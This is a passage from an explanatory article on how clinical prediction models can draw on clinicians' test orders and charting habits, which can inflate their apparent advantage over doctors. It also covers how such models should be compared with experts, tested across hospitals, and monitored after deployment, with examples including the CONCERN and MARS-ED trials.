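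These exclusions avoid false mismatches but leave out important information about the patient, including level of consciousness. Observation patterns may have conveyed some of this information, for instance if nurses checked drowsy patients more often. If every model had included a reliable measure of consciousness, the patterns might have added less in Boston.

The definition of the disease can differ too, as it did in the evaluations of Epic's sepsis model. Of the 84 studies in the review of sepsis deaths, 65 used Sepsis-3 and 19 used billing codes or other criteria, so the definition used at the new hospital may select a different group of patients.

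### Choosing hospitals for the test

A test at a single new hospital could easily mislead. Observation patterns helped in 48% of the 204 eICU hospitals, so a test at one chosen at random would have been about as likely to show a benefit as not. Trajectories helped clearly overall but failed to help in about a quarter of the hospitals. Some of this variation is chance, because the average hospital contributed only about 215 patients and 26 deaths.

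If every hospital in the test belongs to the same chain and follows the same protocols, a model that relies on those protocols will do well at all of them, so the test won't reveal that reliance. Pike proposes comparing hospitals with documented differences in monitoring. Ideally the hospitals would treat similar patients, so that a fall in accuracy would be easier to attribute to how staff measured the patients. Before testing the model, researchers could describe the differences in monitoring by reporting how often each hospital orders each test and at what hours.

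A change of practice within one hospital allows another comparison, because the patients usually stay much the same. In a limited example, Pike trained models on 12,518 patients from the Boston hospital's old intensive-care recording system and tested them on the 7,762 from its replacement. Observation patterns still improved the forecasts, but new software does not necessarily change when nurses check a patient. A stronger test would use a hospital that had moved its routine blood round or changed its vital-signs schedule.

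## Judging an apparent advantage over experts

Suppose a hospital tests a model and a radiologist on 1,000 chest films. Staff took 300 of the films at the bedside with a portable machine, and 60 of those patients died within a year. The other 700 patients stood for an upright film, and 21 of them died within a year. The model has learned only to distinguish the two kinds of film, so it gives every portable film a high risk and every upright film a low one. The radiologist scores each film for signs of disease and ignores how it was taken.

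| | AUC, all films | AUC, portable films | AUC, upright films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Radiologist | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model's 0.74 comes from comparing patients who had different kinds of film. Pairing each of the 81 patients who died with each of the 919 survivors gives 74,439 pairs. In 54.7% of them, the patient who died had a portable film and the survivor had an upright one, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 6.8%, the films were the other way round, so it ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 38.5%, both patients had the same kind of film, so the model scores them as a tie.

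The model would seem to beat a radiologist at predicting death if the hospital published only the first column, but she could easily beat it by also considering whether each film was portable or upright. If she ranked every portable film as higher risk than every upright one, and used signs of disease only to rank films of the same type, her AUC would be 0.82.

A real model would probably also learn something about disease, which makes the problem harder to notice. A model that ranked all the portable films above the others and detected disease less well than the radiologist, with an AUC of 0.60 within each kind of film, would still have an overall AUC of 0.78.

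### Two sources of the advantage

A model can beat an expert because it has context the expert was not given. *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026) tested how well small general-purpose models predict death in patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs. Given only the CT scan, most models did little better than guessing. The best model reached an AUC of 0.69 from the health record alone and 0.72 from the record and scan together. A radiologist who saw only the scan would be at a large disadvantage against that model, however well she read it.

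Comparisons of diagnostic accuracy have the same problem. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compares an AI system's accuracy with published results from four board-certified physicians. Those physicians took each history from a simulated patient instructed to limit what it disclosed about the patient's time in the emergency department. The physicians' cases are also unpublished, which rules out a case-by-case comparison.

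The other source is the judgement of the clinicians who treated the patient. In the constructed example, many films are portable because someone on the ward decided that the patient was too ill to stand. The model's prediction relies on that decision, so when the model scores higher than the radiologist, it is credited with the ward staff's judgement.

The two sources can overlap, but they matter differently to a hospital. A model that combines the scan with the patient's age and medical history may help a radiologist who has no time to look them up. Ward staff learn nothing new from a model that repeats their own judgement.

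Some comparisons score a model on how well it predicts clinicians' decisions. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. It was right for 85.4% of 46,912 visits, compared with 81.6% for triage nurses. Clinicians decide whom to admit, so a perfect model would reproduce their decisions, including the mistaken ones. Such predictions could help a hospital find beds in time, but the model's higher accuracy isn't evidence that it recognises illness better than a nurse.

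### Making the comparison fair

Sometimes the claimed comparison with experts did not take place. ICT&health's *AI predicts complications after surgery more accurately than doctors* (2025) describes a comparison with the risk scores that doctors use, not with doctors themselves. PYMNTS's *AI System Can Predict Cancer Survival Prognosis Better Than Doctors, Researchers Say* quotes a finding that doctors' predictions improved when they had the model's help, which is different from the model predicting better than doctors.

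When experts did take part, they should have had the same information as the model and answered the same question. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, tried to give clinicians the same information as their model, which predicts 33 outcomes in intensive care from a ten-second heart tracing and 801 other inputs. Four clinicians received the tracing and other inputs for 20 patients and predicted four of the outcomes. The clinicians did worse than the model in nine of the 16 resulting comparisons, about as well in five and better in two.

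The researchers conclude that the model outperformed the clinicians, but the evidence is weak. For death in hospital, one clinician did better than the model, one did about as well and two did worse. The published scores fit a sample of seven deaths and 13 survivors, so each death accounts for 14 percentage points of a clinician's sensitivity (the share of deaths correctly predicted). The clinicians also had to answer yes or no. One clinician's score for death is exactly what predicting survival for all 20 patients would give, and those answers would be reasonable for someone who thinks each patient is more likely to live than die.

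Equal information did not remove care-process signals either. The inputs included the time since each measurement, flags for missing values, recent surgery and ventilator use. Two of the four outcomes were treatments: drugs to raise blood pressure, and invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours. The model reached an AUC of 0.97 for ventilation, but 54% of the samples came from patients who had already been on a ventilator during the period the inputs covered. Much of that accuracy may therefore come from predicting that treatment will continue. López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes depend on clinicians' preferences.

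The inputs also left out current medication, which an intensive-care doctor would normally consider. A model trained without medication data can learn to compensate, but a doctor has probably never practised without it, so giving both the same information can still favour the model.

Researchers can instead withhold the context from both the experts and the model. In *CardioLens* (2026), a radiologist and several AI models diagnosed heart disease from the same 32 MRI images per patient, without any history or reports. The radiologist was highly accurate, so the images contained enough information for the diagnosis, but the models did much worse. This design is harder to achieve for predictions of death, because the images themselves can reveal the ward or the scanner.

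Having a model measure something specific limits how much of a care-process signal it can pass on. *AI could improve doctors' ability to predict survival using heart scans* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a study in which software and experienced clinicians both measured heart function from MRI scans. The software's measurements were slightly but significantly better at identifying people at increased risk of death. A care-process signal could affect this result only by altering the measurements, so it has much less influence than in a network that predicts death directly. The result is evidence that the software measured heart function better, not that it found a sign of disease clinicians had overlooked.

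Researchers can compare the model with the experts within groups of patients who received similar care, without collecting new readings. In the constructed example, the comparison uses only the 28,659 pairs of patients with the same kind of film. The radiologist ranks 70% of these pairs correctly, while the model does no better than guessing. But small groups give imprecise results. Only 21 of the patients with upright films died, so the radiologist's AUC of 0.70 in that group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83. As with matching, the comparison can also hide a real ability to recognise severe illness if severity determined which kind of film each patient had.

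### A mortality model tested on screening films

A study can avoid many of these problems if its participants all had examinations under one protocol, for reasons unrelated to their health. Lu and colleagues did this with their network for predicting long-term mortality, which they developed on 85,748 films from 41,856 participants in PLCO, an American cancer screening trial. They tested it on other PLCO participants and on heavy smokers from a second trial, NLST.

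A network might plausibly find something in a film that radiologists do not use. A radiologist may read thousands of films in a career but rarely learns what happened to those patients ten years later. A network trained to predict death is given the outcome for every film in its training set.

The films were unusually uniform, all taken upright and from back to front. The participants were volunteers aged 55 to 74, and those in PLCO had no symptoms. The trials' schedules determined when people had a film, so neither the technique nor the decision to order a film indicates that a doctor was worried. The model in the constructed example would score 0.50 on these films.

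| Information used | AUC, PLCO (12-year mortality) | AUC, NLST (6-year mortality) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' findings | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Network | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Risk factors | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Findings and risk factors | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Findings, risk factors and network | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gap between 0.58 and 0.75 may overstate the model's advantage over radiologists, because the radiologists were not trying to predict death. They recorded findings that might need medical attention, such as a lung nodule or an enlarged heart, and Lu and colleagues used nine of these as predictors. Most people had none of the nine, so the findings could not rank them against each other. A radiologist asked for each person's chance of dying within 12 years might have done much better, even just by noticing who looked old.

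The network probably did use age. Lu and colleagues mapped the areas that most influenced its predictions, and the maps sometimes highlighted the outlines of the breasts and chest wall. They note that these outlines convey age, sex and build. The risk factors, which included these three, smoking and past illness, predicted death about as well as the network in both trials.

Including the network still raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 in PLCO and from 0.70 to 0.73 in NLST. In PLCO, 53% of people in the network's highest risk group died, compared with 3.8% in the lowest. After adjustment for the findings and risk factors, the death rate in the highest group was still 4.8 times that in the lowest.

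Some of this gain may come from measuring known risks in more detail. For example, the risk factors included smoking only as current, former or never, while a film may show how much damage smoking has done. That would be useful information about the patient's state, but not a sign of disease unknown to experts.

A few care-process signals could remain despite the uniform technique. PLCO had ten sites, and the researchers split its participants at random, so films from the same site could appear in both training and testing. They don't report the AUC for each site. The results from NLST, which had 21 sites, make it less likely that site signatures alone explain the model's performance. One high-risk film also showed wires from earlier chest surgery, a trace of treatment.

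As in the mammogram study, the network could also have used the date of the film. People joined PLCO between 1993 and 2001, and follow-up ended in 2009 or after 13 years, so the trial had more time to record deaths among early participants. The effect is probably small, because half of the participants had between 10.5 and 12.9 years of follow-up.

Lu and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that an ordinary chest X-ray contains information about long-term survival that is not captured in the recorded findings. It doesn't show that the network predicts death better than radiologists can. *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs* describes a later model that was tested on participants from the same two trials and on 407 patients with lung cancer, so much of the evidence comes from the same volunteers.

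### A blood-test score compared with treating doctors

A recent claim that a model outperforms doctors comes from an emergency department in Maastricht, the Netherlands. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial of RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that predicts death within 31 days. The trial included 1,303 patients, of whom 90 died. Doctors in one group saw the score after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan, while those in the other group did not.

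The score had an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers also asked the doctors three questions about each patient. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* gives the wording of these questions.

| Question | Answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| How severely ill is the patient? | 1 to 10 | 0.76 |
| How concerned is the doctor about the patient's health? | 1 to 10 | 0.74 |
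| Would the doctor be surprised if the patient died within 31 days? | Yes or no | 0.73 |

This comparison is stronger than most. The doctors were treating the patients and could examine and talk to them, so a lack of access to the patients does not explain the score's advantage. In an earlier study at the same hospital, *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021), a model outperformed four physicians, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.74, but the physicians saw only a simulated record. The test included 100 patients, 13 of whom died. The model identified 12 of the 13, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 64% to nearly 100%, much wider than the published 87% to 95%.

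The main weakness of the newer trial is that only the third question is about death. A doctor may be very concerned about a patient with a dangerous but treatable infection, and less concerned about someone with advanced cancer who is comfortable today but unlikely to live a month. Rating the first patient as more severely ill is correct, but it lowers the doctor's AUC if the second patient dies and the first survives.

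The third question is about death but allows only two answers, so all patients with the same answer are tied. Reducing RISKINDEX to a yes or no would lower its AUC too. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients who died and those who survived, the best single cut-off would give an AUC of about 0.76, close to the doctors' 0.73. Asking doctors for a percentage would have made the comparison fairer.

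Treatment may also have made the doctors' predictions look less accurate than they were. If doctors gave the most intensive care to the patients who worried them most, and that care saved some of those patients, their concern would look like a false alarm. Treatment can make the score look less accurate in the same way, but probably to a lesser extent, because doctors act on their own concern and hardly acted on the score.

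RISKINDEX may also have drawn on clinicians' judgement. According to the study protocol, its inputs are age, sex and the results of blood tests available in the first two hours. Van Doorn and colleagues' model also received the time of the laboratory request and an input marking whether each test was present. If RISKINDEX can detect which results are missing, some of its advantage over the doctors could come from test orders placed by those doctors or their colleagues. A process-only baseline on the same patients would show how well those orders predict outcomes.

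Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients, and 45 patients died in each group. The doctors may already have been treating the high-risk patients appropriately, or they may have ignored useful warnings. For some patients, there may have been no treatment that would help. The trial was too small to detect most clinical effects, and it does not distinguish between these explanations.

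RISKINDEX ranked patients by risk of death better than the doctors' answers did. It is unknown whether RISKINDEX detected illness the doctors had missed.

### Conclusions that different results permit

The table applies only if the developer has ruled out leakage and each difference is too large to be due to chance. With a few dozen patients, the conclusion is usually "cannot tell".

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
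|---|---|
| The model beats a risk score, or experts who answered a different question | Cannot tell whether it beats experts at predicting the outcome |
| The model beats experts who had less information, and the lead disappears when they get the same information | The model had an advantage in information, not in interpreting it |
| The model leads overall but not among patients who received similar care | The overall lead does not show that it reads disease better. Cannot tell whether it relied on care or on severity that determined the care |
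| The model leads overall and among patients who received similar care, and the experts had the same information and question | Good evidence that it gets more from that information, though unrecorded care-process signals could contribute |
| A process-only baseline also beats the experts, and measurements add almost nothing to it | The model may predict well, but there is no evidence that it detects disease the experts miss |
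| Measurements add a lot to a strong process-only baseline | The measurements contain information that the recorded care does not. Cannot tell whether experts miss it without a fair comparison |
| The model leads only after the recognition proxy | No evidence of an advantage before clinicians act. Cannot tell whether the later lead comes from their actions or from fuller data |
| The model leads before the recognition proxy, with comparable periods for patients with and without the outcome | Good evidence of early prediction, though clinicians may have been worried before they acted |
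| The lead persists at hospitals with different care practices, where a process-only baseline fails | Local habits captured by the baseline do not explain the lead |
| The lead persists at a new hospital, and so does the baseline's accuracy | The model transfers, but cannot tell which information it uses |
| The lead disappears at a new hospital | The advantage does not transfer there. Cannot tell whether care practices, patients or data recording are responsible |
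| The model beats experts' recorded findings on images taken under one protocol | The images contain further information about the outcome. Cannot tell whether experts asked to predict it would do worse |

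## Deciding when a care-process signal may be used

A model that detects clinicians' worry can help a patient if its output alerts someone who can act, even though it reveals nothing the clinicians missed. For example, a night nurse may be worried about a patient whom the doctor last saw at noon. According to *When Nurses Worry*, nurses are well placed to notice subtle changes before there are measurable signs of decline, but they do not always raise their concerns.

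### A warning system built from nurses' concern

Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues built CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, to pass this worry on. As Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) describe in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, the model counts nurses' entries in the record without using their values, so a heart rate of 60 counts the same as one of 160. It covers 15 kinds of entry over the previous 12 hours, including vital signs, comments on them, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. It separates entries of each kind by whether nurses commonly make them at that hour. The model also uses the time and 21 topics from nursing notes, such as chest pain or general concern.

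Some of these signals make sense only to someone who knows clinical work. Nurses told the researchers that they typically comment on an oxygen reading when they have to keep adjusting a patient's extra oxygen to keep the reading normal. The reading looks normal while the patient gets worse, so a model that uses only the reading could miss the decline.

The researchers compared CONCERN with two standard scores based on vital signs. An event 48 hours after a high CONCERN score was about as likely as an event 6 hours after a high score on either of the others. The claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier comes from this comparison of how informative the scores are at different times before an event. It does not mean that CONCERN flagged each patient 42 hours before the other scores did. The events also included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care.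 Clinicians decide on both, so the model was partly predicting what worried staff would do next.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published the trial's protocol as *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The trial assigned whole hospital units at random, because staff move between patients. In the intervention units, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red score beside each patient's name. The researchers set the thresholds so that 2 to 3% of patients would score red and 20 to 25% yellow. Patients had no score for their first 12 hours, and the trial excluded those in hospice or palliative care.

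The results were published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 and covered 74 units in four hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays with CONCERN. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, an analysis of the same trial, gives the corresponding hazard ratio as 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778).

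Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, though the protocol had not listed sepsis as an outcome. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, although the protocol's aim was to reduce them. Earlier transfers may be one way the system saved lives. If so, a hospital without spare intensive-care beds might benefit less.

The trial is strong evidence that showing staff their colleagues' concern can help patients, but it has several limits:

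- The comparison was with usual care. The trial does not show that nursing patterns work better than an equally visible score based on vital signs.
- Staff in the intervention units knew they had the score, and the protocol gave them about 30 minutes of training. Some of the benefit may have come from the training or from extra attention to deterioration.
- The protocol allowed the researchers to update the model between phases, so the results may not belong to a single version.
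- All four hospitals belonged to two health systems in the northeastern United States. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* describes a later study in which the modelling approach also predicted deterioration in data from 208 hospitals, but that study did not test whether it saved lives there.

A follow-up analysis by Lee, Cato and colleagues, *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, found that among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, mortality was lower for patients from CONCERN units. But if the score led staff to transfer more patients, some of the additional patients were probably less sick. That would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if the transfers helped nobody. The comparison of all patients in the trial does not have this problem.

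Local charting habits could also affect the score. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who did not work on the trial, points out that charting varies between hospitals, units and individual nurses. Nurses may also enter vital signs late on a busy shift, which could delay a warning. She adds that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry through charting. That could make the score more useful, but would change what an entry means.

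### How alerts change the data

A clinical-judgement signal is harder to use safely when the model's output affects the behaviour that produced the signal. In Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' example of the worried doctor, the model still reports a high risk after her test comes back normal. Her response could then change the data:

1. The doctor sees the high risk and departs from her usual practice to find out why, perhaps by ordering more tests.
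2. The new orders enter the record, where the model may treat them as further signs of danger.
3. Orders now come partly from doctors' worry and partly from the model, so they no longer mean what they meant in the training data.

Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients. Thirty of those tested deteriorate, compared with 18 of the other 900. The hospital then introduces a model whose alerts prompt tests for 200 of the 900, chosen no better than at random. About four of those 200 will deteriorate, so the rate among tested patients falls from 30% to about 11% (34 of 300). A model that still assigns a 30% risk to patients with a test order now overstates their average risk almost threefold.

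Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, measured parts of such a loop in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. They recorded the output of BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing, for 212 patients. Predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even among patients who deteriorated within the next 8 hours. Laboratory testing also increased after alarms (hazard ratio 1.84), though this does not prove that the alarms caused the tests.

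If the alarms did cause some of the tests, the two effects could reinforce each other. Patients with recent results would get higher scores, more alarms and more tests. A patient whom nobody was worried about would have old results and a low score, so the model would be least likely to warn about them, even though a warning is most needed when staff have not noticed a problem.

The effect can also carry over into the next version of a model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency admission in Scotland. When researchers developed version 4, general practitioners could already see version 3 scores and might have acted on them. If a doctor kept a high-risk patient out of hospital, the new training data would show warning signs followed by no admission. A model trained on those data could give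 similar patients a lower risk, and they might then lose the help that had kept them well.

Care can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment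 from the patients who would have benefited most.

Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the hospital instead does not treat the first group, only 20 of them survive, while the second group's survival does not change. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

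Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whether or not the model was initially accurate. Their proof covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. But if the hospital had previously treated no one and began treating patients with a good prognosis, the same rise in AUC would mean that those patients were now doing better. Interpreting the change in AUC therefore requires knowing who received treatment before.

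They also prove that, in the same simple case, a model has been useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated (its predicted risks match the actual risks) both before and after a hospital starts acting on it. For example, if 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survive in both periods, acting on the forecast has not changed that group's survival.

Retraining can make the harm worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. That patient and others like them are refused ECMO and die. The retrained model then predicts 0%, because it has learned from a treatment signal that its own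 predictions created.

A model can appear less accurate when its warnings work. If staff respond to a prediction of dangerously low blood pressure and prevent it, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a hospital may abandon a useful model because of these apparent errors.

Both effects could occur with CONCERN, because its developers trained it to predict unplanned transfers to intensive care, among other events. A transfer prompted by a red score would make the score look accurate even if the patient did not need intensive care, while a red score that led staff to prevent a crisis on the ward would look like a false alarm. The randomised comparison of deaths is much better evidence of benefit than the score's accuracy after launch.

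### Which signals suit which use

Balcarcel and colleagues distinguish models that only estimate risk from models that influence treatment, for which developers need to understand cause and effect. The table applies that distinction to five uses and the three kinds of care-process signal.

| Use | Clinical-judgement signals | Setting signals | Treatment signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting hospital statistics | Only if hospitals order care in similar ways | Not if they identify the hospital under comparison | Only treatment from before admission |
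| Alerting a team to its own concerns | Yes | Yes, to account for ward routine | Yes, as signs of concern |
| Triage before assessment | Only if already available, such as a referral | Only after checks at each site | Only earlier treatment, and never to justify withholding usual care |
| Choosing treatment | Yes, to account for why doctors treated past patients | Yes, to account for differences in care | Yes, with the effect of each option estimated separately |
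| Claiming a new biological finding | Only in the comparison model | Only in the comparison model | Only in the comparison model |

**Hospital statistics.** Analysts adjust death rates for how sick each hospital's patients were, so that hospitals with sicker patients do not look worse than they are. The adjustment does not directly affect anyone's treatment, but it can make hospitals that order more tests look better than they are. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 similar patients and 50 deaths, and the adjustment model assigns a 10% risk to patients with a lactate test and 3.75% to the rest. If one hospital tests 200 patients, the model predicts 50 deaths there. If the other tests 600, the model predicts 75, and the hospital appears to have prevented a third of its expected deaths only because it ordered more tests. Using treatments given during the stay causes a similar problem, because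 complications from poor care can lead to more treatment and make patients look sicker on arrival.

When a model alerts the care team, its developer can use clinicians' concern openly, as long as staff know what the score means. A doctor who sees a red CONCERN score should understand that nurses have been watching the patient unusually closely, and should not count the score as independent confirmation of the nurses' worry. Data on the care setting can help separate worry from routine, since hourly checks are a stronger sign of worry on an ordinary ward than in intensive care.

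Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest using care-process signals to find disagreements between models. One model estimates risk from what doctors did after a scan for blood clots in the lungs, and another estimates it from the scan itself. If the first predicts a low risk and the second a high one, either the doctors have missed something or the image model has misread the scan, so someone should check.

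A triage model that ranks patients before a doctor has seen them cannot use that doctor's orders, so its developer should test it using only the information available when patients arrive. Developers should be especially careful with signals that reflect treatment. The low death rate among asthmatics with pneumonia, for example, depended on care that they could have lost if a model had given them a low triage score.

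To decide whether to give a treatment, a doctor needs to know how the patient would do with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate both, preferably using data from randomised trials. If researchers use ordinary records instead, they have to account for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, including how worried the doctor was. A clinical-judgement signal can therefore be useful in the analysis, even though it is a poor reason to treat.

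Adding past treatment as another input does not solve the problem. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that treatment often raises the predicted risk in such models. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so a helpful drug can look like a sign of danger.

**Biological findings.** Claiming that a model has found something biological has the strictest requirements, because the claim is about the source of the model's accuracy. Care-process signals belong in the process-only baseline that the model has to beat. A trial showing that the model saves lives would not support the claim, since CONCERN appears to have saved lives by using what nurses already suspected.

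### Reporting and monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch.

Before launch, developers should publish a list of the model's inputs, with where each one comes from, when it becomes available, and which kind of signal it may carry. They should also report how often and at what hours each ward orders the tests the model relies on, because without those figures nobody can tell later whether ordering has changed.

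After launch, the hospital should save each prediction with its inputs at the time, the model version, who saw the result and what happened next. Noori and colleagues propose a standard record for this. In Bern, their log showed that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came in the first hour after admission to intensive care, when doctors were already paying close attention. Alarm rates in that hour were similar for patients who later deteriorated and those who remained stable, so the unit stopped sending doctors these early alerts.

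Ordering rates are most informative when the hospital tracks them separately for patients with and without alerts. If lactate tests increase only after alerts, the model may be changing the data it depends on. If they increase in both groups, a new protocol is a more likely explanation. Either way, developers should check whether an order still predicts the outcome as strongly as it did in the training data.

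A model's AUC can stay high while its forecasts become much less useful for planning. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model of emergency admissions, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, through six later years. Its AUC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it still ranked patients well, but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Hospitals can detect this kind of decline by comparing the number of predicted outcomes with the number that occurred, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* did each month for a readmission model in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

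Successful treatment complicates these checks by making correct alerts look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would deteriorate without help. Staff prevent 20 of those cases, so only 20% of alerts appear correct. Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changed the overall rate of the outcome. In this example, the rate fell by 2 percentage points. Dividing that by the 10% of patients flagged gives 20 percentage points, and adding these to the observed 20% gives the true 40%.

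In the simulations, the share of correct alerts appeared about 65% too low when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, even though the model had not changed. The correction worked well in these simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps. Outcomes among patients without alerts need no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. If more of these patients deteriorate, the model may therefore be missing more cases, or the patient population may have changed.

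Hospitals should repeat the checks whenever they reschedule routine blood draws, introduce a standard set of orders or change how nurses chart. Retraining may restore accuracy after such a change, but the new data will include the effects of the model's own alerts.

The cleanest way to separate those effects is to hide the scores for some randomly chosen patients or wards while the model continues to run. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes ethically difficult once the score is part of normal care, because patients without it may be at greater risk. The best time to do this is therefore during the initial rollout, when some wards will have to wait for the system anyway.
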